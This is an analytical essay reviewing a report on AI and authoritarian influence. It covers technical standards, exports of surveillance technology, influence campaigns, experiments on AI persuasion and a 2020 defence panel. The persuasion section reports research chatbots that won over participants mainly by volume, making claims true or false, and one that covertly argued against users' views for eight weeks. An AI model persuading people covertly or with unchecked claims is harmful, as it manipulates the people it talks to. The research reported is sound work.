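In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) find that almost no country could feasibly be self-sufficient in AI, which requires everything from minerals and energy to chips, models and skilled people. By their count, even the EU lacks a lead in computing hardware, though it leads in every other layer. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies, spreads its purchases among suppliers and uses technical standards to make switching easier. The two think tanks that produced the study take donations from American cloud companies, which would lose business if governments built their own systems. Still, the shortage of chip makers is not in dispute, and Wright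 never proposed self-sufficiency.

### Why voluntary standards matter

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together. Nobody can force one on a powerful democracy, and Wright notes that Europe and North America can also rely on bodies where their own companies are strong, such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). He gives four reasons why the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) still matter for fragile democracies:

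- Countries without the resources to write standards often adopt the ones these bodies publish, including countries that have accepted Chinese infrastructure and surveillance technology.
- Standards for measuring quality and safety can make the public in new markets more willing to accept AI products.
- A standard can favour one country's products and secure a commercial advantage.
- The design of a standard can give individuals more protection or less.

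China also influences standards outside standards-setting meetings. Wright points to its huge internal market, its translation of more than 500 domestic standards into English, and the standardisation clauses in its agreements with partner countries.

In *Digital Sovereignty*, Berjon doubts that standards change much by themselves, because the companies that control digital infrastructure can deploy the standards they like and avoid the rest. This is a good objection where a few companies dominate a market. It is weaker against Wright's first reason, which concerns a ministry with few engineers that buys a complete system and accepts the specification that comes with it.

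Wright's first case is the Digital Object Architecture, a scheme for giving digital objects permanent identifiers. Academic publishers use such identifiers for journal articles, where they are harmless. Wright reports that, according to many experts, authoritarian governments tried to build the scheme into ITU standards for connected devices, so that each device would have a unique, persistent identifier registered with a government. Police could then have traced a person's car, phone and household appliances through one register, even in a country that kept its other databases separate. Wright treats such a register as dangerous but does not show that any country put one into use.

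The second case is a standard for "smart" street lights, proposed by the Chinese companies ZTE and China Mobile and accepted in June 2019. It includes an option to add video monitoring and reportedly reflects the design of ZTE's product. The option is an affordance in Wright's sense because a town that buys the lights to save electricity acquires a network that can later carry cameras. A tender that requires the standard would also give ZTE a commercial advantage. But cities can put cameras on lamp posts without any international standard, and Wright names no city that chose its lights because of this one.

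Wright is careful not to exaggerate China's position. China's share of the secretariats that run ISO's technical committees and working groups rose between 2011 and 2018 but was still under 10 per cent, while the EU, Britain, the United States and Japan together held almost all the rest. Wright accepts that China's expertise gives it a legitimate role, and warns that splitting the standards bodies would escalate global competition. He mentions a rumour that China was considering an Asian standards organisation of its own. Because China's share was rising, the 2018 figure is a poor guide to its position in 2026.

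### Four steps for civil society

Wright first calls for new funding and for partnerships that link technical experts in rich democracies with local human rights and consumer groups. Second, he recommends aiming for "ambiguous, overlapping global AI governance" that involves governments, companies, academics and civil society without worsening the rivalry between the United States and China. Third, he wants civil society to promote standards that build in privacy and discourage centralised data. He expects more resistance from companies such as Facebook, whose business depends on personal data, than from Microsoft or Apple. Finally, he recommends monitoring the standards bodies and explaining their proposals to countries with little expertise. The ITU is not transparent about how it reaches decisions, and civil society representatives rarely attend standard-setting meetings.

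Monitoring is the most practical of these proposals. A small group of specialists could have read the street-light standard, noticed the video option and told interested governments to leave it out of their tenders.

Overlapping governance is workable, and to a large extent it already exists. Berjon defends systems with several decision-making centres, each with limited powers, because they are resilient and have strong democratic properties. But Berjon also requires an overarching set of rules that binds all the centres, a condition missing from Wright's phrase. Without such rules, a company that meets resistance in one body can take its proposal to another. Large companies and governments can afford to send people to every meeting, unlike a consumer group in Nairobi.

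Ambiguity is harder to defend as a goal. It may help diplomats, since Washington and Beijing can both stay in an organisation without either having to accept its authority. But engineers need exact specifications, and citizens need to know which body made a decision and how to challenge it. Civil society groups that pursued ambiguity in the second step would make the fourth step harder for themselves.

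## The contest over fragile democracies, and how the report was received

In part three, Wright discusses the competition over swing states. A ministry that buys a foreign system because it has few engineers of its own is part of this competition. His examples of swing states are Indonesia, Hungary, India and countries across sub-Saharan Africa. Many are fragile democracies, and others have would-be authoritarian governments "that have yet to entrench themselves". The term "swing state" comes from American elections, where it means a state that either party could win. The comparison is loose, because a government can deal with both sides, for example by buying cameras from China and weapons from the United States.

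Wright's main example is the smart city, where connected sensors, cameras and software help run traffic, lighting and policing. IBM had promoted the idea years earlier, but by 2020 China was building integrated urban surveillance networks at what Wright calls "an incredible pace". He expects demand from India's growing cities and from the extra billion people likely to be born in Africa in the coming decades. If the leading democracies offer these societies no alternative, he writes, "the authoritarian model will succeed by default". He compares the Chinese offer to a free lunch, which few people will refuse if they have no other food and hundreds of millions of Chinese seem to be eating well.

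This assumes that governments buy Chinese systems because they want better cities and have no alternative. Some probably do, but an interior minister who wants to watch the opposition will see strong privacy protection as a defect and won't buy a democratic alternative at any price. Even a well-meaning mayor needs financing, installation and years of maintenance. Wright suggests joint design, low costs, open-source software and global foundations with local understanding, but these are a weak alternative to a company that offers a finished system and often a loan.

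Swing states also act for political reasons of their own. In June 2020, two months before the report came out, India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, after a deadly clash on the border. It did so without waiting for a rival to TikTok from a democratic country.

### Who pays for protection

Wright thinks "a profound market failure" does more than anything else to help authoritarian influence abroad. Advertisers spent about $84 billion on social media in 2019, so technology companies built excellent tools for finding receptive people and holding their attention, but nobody pays on a similar scale for tools that protect people from manipulation. One of the advertising tools is microtargeting, which uses personal data to decide who sees which message. It works for political propaganda as well as for selling shoes, as the consultancy Cambridge Analytica showed when it exploited Facebook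 data for political campaigns.

One kind of market failure occurs when the people who make a decision do not bear all the harm it causes. A company that lets a foreign campaign run on its platform, for example, keeps the advertising revenue, while the damage to an election falls on the whole country, including people who have never opened the app.

Protection also costs money. Facebook warned investors in July 2018 about the expense of dealing with disinformation and other abuses, and its shares fell. Wright thinks the expense largely explains why the company preferred cheap automated moderation, although good moderation also needs many people. Fragile democracies suffer most. Facebook expected most of its new users to come from the Asia-Pacific region, but it did not carry its moderation manuals over to foreign markets and struggled with the dozens of languages it supported.

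The *Financial Times* article that Wright cites for the investors' alarm weakens one part of this. It reported that Facebook's shares had risen above their 2018 peak to a record high in January 2020, so the alarm had lasted about eighteen months. Facebook could afford far more moderation than it paid for, but it lacked a reason to spend more, especially in countries where it earned little per user. Governments could give it a reason through fines or legal liability, though a small country acting alone would find that hard.

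### Campaigns before and after language models

Wright argues that authoritarian governments were already using the opportunities AI gives them, and cites a survey by Diego Martin and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University that found 53 foreign influence efforts against 24 countries between 2013 and 2018. But the survey covers online influence in general, and Wright says elsewhere in the report that most bots, the automated accounts such campaigns often use, did not yet run on sophisticated AI. He also reports that bots published perhaps a fifth of all tweets about the 2016 American presidential election and a third of those about Brexit. These figures measure how active propagandists were, not whether they changed any voter's mind, and the count of 53 leaves out campaigns that nobody noticed.

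Wright's account of how campaigns work is more useful. AI could already produce convincing fake images and voices in 2020, but it lacked context and creativity, so an effective campaign needed a team of humans and machines. Defenders needed people too, because software would often miss an attacker who put a real photograph in a false setting, cropped it misleadingly or labelled a fake as satire, which Facebook's ban on deepfakes allowed. The attackers were governments willing to spend heavily on this human labour, while the companies that had to pay for the defence had little to gain.

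Language models have since taken over part of the planning and writing of influence campaigns, which people still direct. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to churn out articles. DiResta accepts that AI can make foreign campaigns larger and better, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

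### Can a machine change a voter's mind?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can persuade. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral.

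The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity.

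Most of the advantage seems to have come from volume. The models wrote almost 300 words per reply and answered at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones, and both persuaded about equally well. Wright expected AI's poor grasp of context to hold propagandists back, but that weakness matters less if a large number of plausible claims is enough to persuade people.

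The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, which are easier to beat than a champion debater. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

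But these experiments recruit people to sit through an argument, which a foreign government can't do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

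The two results are compatible, because persuasion depends on reach as well as skill. Suppose a foreign campaign gets 20,000 people in a country of 10 million to talk to its chatbot for 15 minutes, and each person's opinion moves by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The country's average opinion moves by less than 0.03 points, and most of that wears off within a year. Careful targeting in a close election could make a small shift matter more, but the main difficulty is finding the right voters and getting them to talk.

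In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI to persuade people, and argues that there is no sign of it working in the real world. That is a fair challenge, but people running covert campaigns try not to leave signs, and Dean Jackson says in an interview that the American government may have dismantled much of its capacity to look for them (Jackson and Hendrix 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). Tadepalli also describes a study in which models talked to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and moved them several times as much as typical political advertisements do. Poland is one of the wavering democracies Wright names, but it is much richer than most of his swing states, so the result may not carry over to Kenya or Indonesia.

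Russian campaigns may not depend on persuasion. Jackson and Hendrix describe research by Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and others at Clemson University, who followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. The campaign behind the stories, known as Storm-1516, aimed to change what people talk about, which it can do even if the people who look up a made-up scandal don't believe it. Experiments that measure agreement with a policy would miss this influence, which is close to what NED means by distorting politics.

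### Choice Shield and other defences

Wright wants engineers and civil society groups to build defences together. The tools should be cheap, preferably open source and usable in many countries, and should be developed with local partners who know their own country's politics. He asks funders to support technical staff for years at a time, since projects that start shortly before an election tend to end after it. He also wants platforms to pay for proper moderation in every country where they operate, and he stresses the importance of independent news outlets and public broadcasting.

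This is sensible, but Wright also warns, in an aside, that political concerns in rich countries, such as algorithmic discrimination, should not overshadow the threats to fragile democracies. That warning is mistaken, because algorithmic discrimination is surely one of those threats, as when a police camera keeps misidentifying members of an ethnic minority.

His example of a joint project is Choice Shield, an app or browser extension that would let people decide how many manipulated images they see on social media and which organisations judge whether an image is manipulated. Users would do the filtering themselves, so nobody would have to censor anything. Two 2019 studies that tested prototypes found "considerable appetite" for this sort of control. Wright was one of the developers, but he makes this clear only in an endnote. Choice Shield does not appear to have been released to the public,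 at least under that name.

People would have had to install such a tool, and those who worry least about manipulation are the least likely to do so. The rating organisations would have needed staff in many languages, the same expensive labour that Facebook was avoiding. Platforms can also object, and Wright mentions that Facebook put legal pressure on the makers of an earlier tool that gave users more control. A filter for doctored images also does nothing about a chatbot that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, so the moderation and independent journalism on his list have probably held up better than the software.

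### The panel of November 2020

Wright wrote the report for civil society, but the fullest recorded response to it came at an event for defence officials. On 10 November 2020 he presented it to a panel in a series that the US Joint Staff's Strategic Multilayer Assessment programme (SMA) ran with the British defence ministry's science laboratory. The agenda, SMA's *Artificial Intelligence, COVID, and Global Democratic-authoritarian Competition* (2020), lists him as setting the scene with "his recent report". His slides follow the report's four parts, with small changes for the audience. The "ideas for civil society" became "ideas for policy", and the advice to "resist" sharp power in international bodies became advice to "manage" it.

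In SMA's summary of the discussion, the other three speakers do not comment on the report itself, but much of what they said bears on it. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, agreed that China subsidises and sells surveillance technology to gain influence, and that these sales make it easier for other governments to follow its example. She thought Beijing cared mainly about its regime's security and regional dominance, and less about making other countries resemble China. In her view, the technology's effects depended on local politics and on how hard democratic institutions pushed back.

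Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, drawing on a survey of swing states, said that Thailand wanted Chinese technology but was careful to keep its strong relations with the United States and Israel. He had heard similar things from the Philippines and Ethiopia. He pointed out that Ethiopia could use the same equipment against the militant group Al-Shabaab or against dissidents. He also said that no other country, "not even Russia", was pursuing suppression the way China did.

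Russia has since moved some way in that direction. Moscow police have used facial recognition software from Russian companies in the metro to detain people they expected to attend protests. This supports Weiss's view that a regime's own interests matter more than a Chinese sales campaign, and it hardly contradicts Feldstein, who was describing 2020.

### Do the exports carry the model with them?

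Research on the surveillance trade gives some support to both Wright and his fellow panellists. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja and co-authors, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest, but found no such pattern for American AI. The imports also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. This is roughly what Wright feared, but a government already preparing a crackdown would also buy cameras, so the purchases may be a result of the decline rather than a cause. The link with unrest suggests that many buyers knew what they wanted, which is hard to reconcile with a model that wins by default.

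Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of demand for surveillance technology in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Myanmar's military rulers want Chinese-style monitoring, but Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia are also interested in facial recognition and "safe city" systems. These governments arguably share a wish for more control over their populations, whatever their ideology.

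The commentary also offers the best argument for Wright's focus on fragile states. China built its surveillance over decades on top of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, and even there recorded incidents of dissent have kept rising, though better recording could explain some of the rise. A semi-democratic government that could never have built all this can now buy important parts of it as a package. AI may therefore change less in China than in a country whose government is still trying to become authoritarian. Carrozza and colleagues add that a facial-recognition network connected to national identity records is hard to remove even after the government that bought it has lost power, which is Wright's point about affordances. Their piece introduces a three-year project and gives few figures, so it makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how large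 it is.

Paul Nemitz, the European Commission official on the panel, was more worried about companies. SMA reports that he saw power concentrating in a few Silicon Valley firms that know how to use data to influence people, and that he expected AI to increase that power. He said the task was now to democratise the digital rather than to digitise democracy. Wright partly agrees, since he traces the market failure to a technology industry dominated by the United States. But he treats the companies mainly as a weak point that foreign governments exploit, whereas Nemitz sees their power as a problem in itself. The persuasion research has made Nemitz's worry more concrete. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the best models could decide which positions the models will argue for, even if both sides in a dispute could use them.

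### After the panel

There seems to be no full published review of Wright's report. The Forum kept working on the report's subjects, and Feldstein wrote the main essay in its 2022 collection on AI surveillance. Weber's 2025 report on data-centric authoritarianism comes closest to Wright's argument about joined-up data. The overlap is weak evidence of Wright's influence, because the Forum had commissioned his report as part of an existing programme on these themes.
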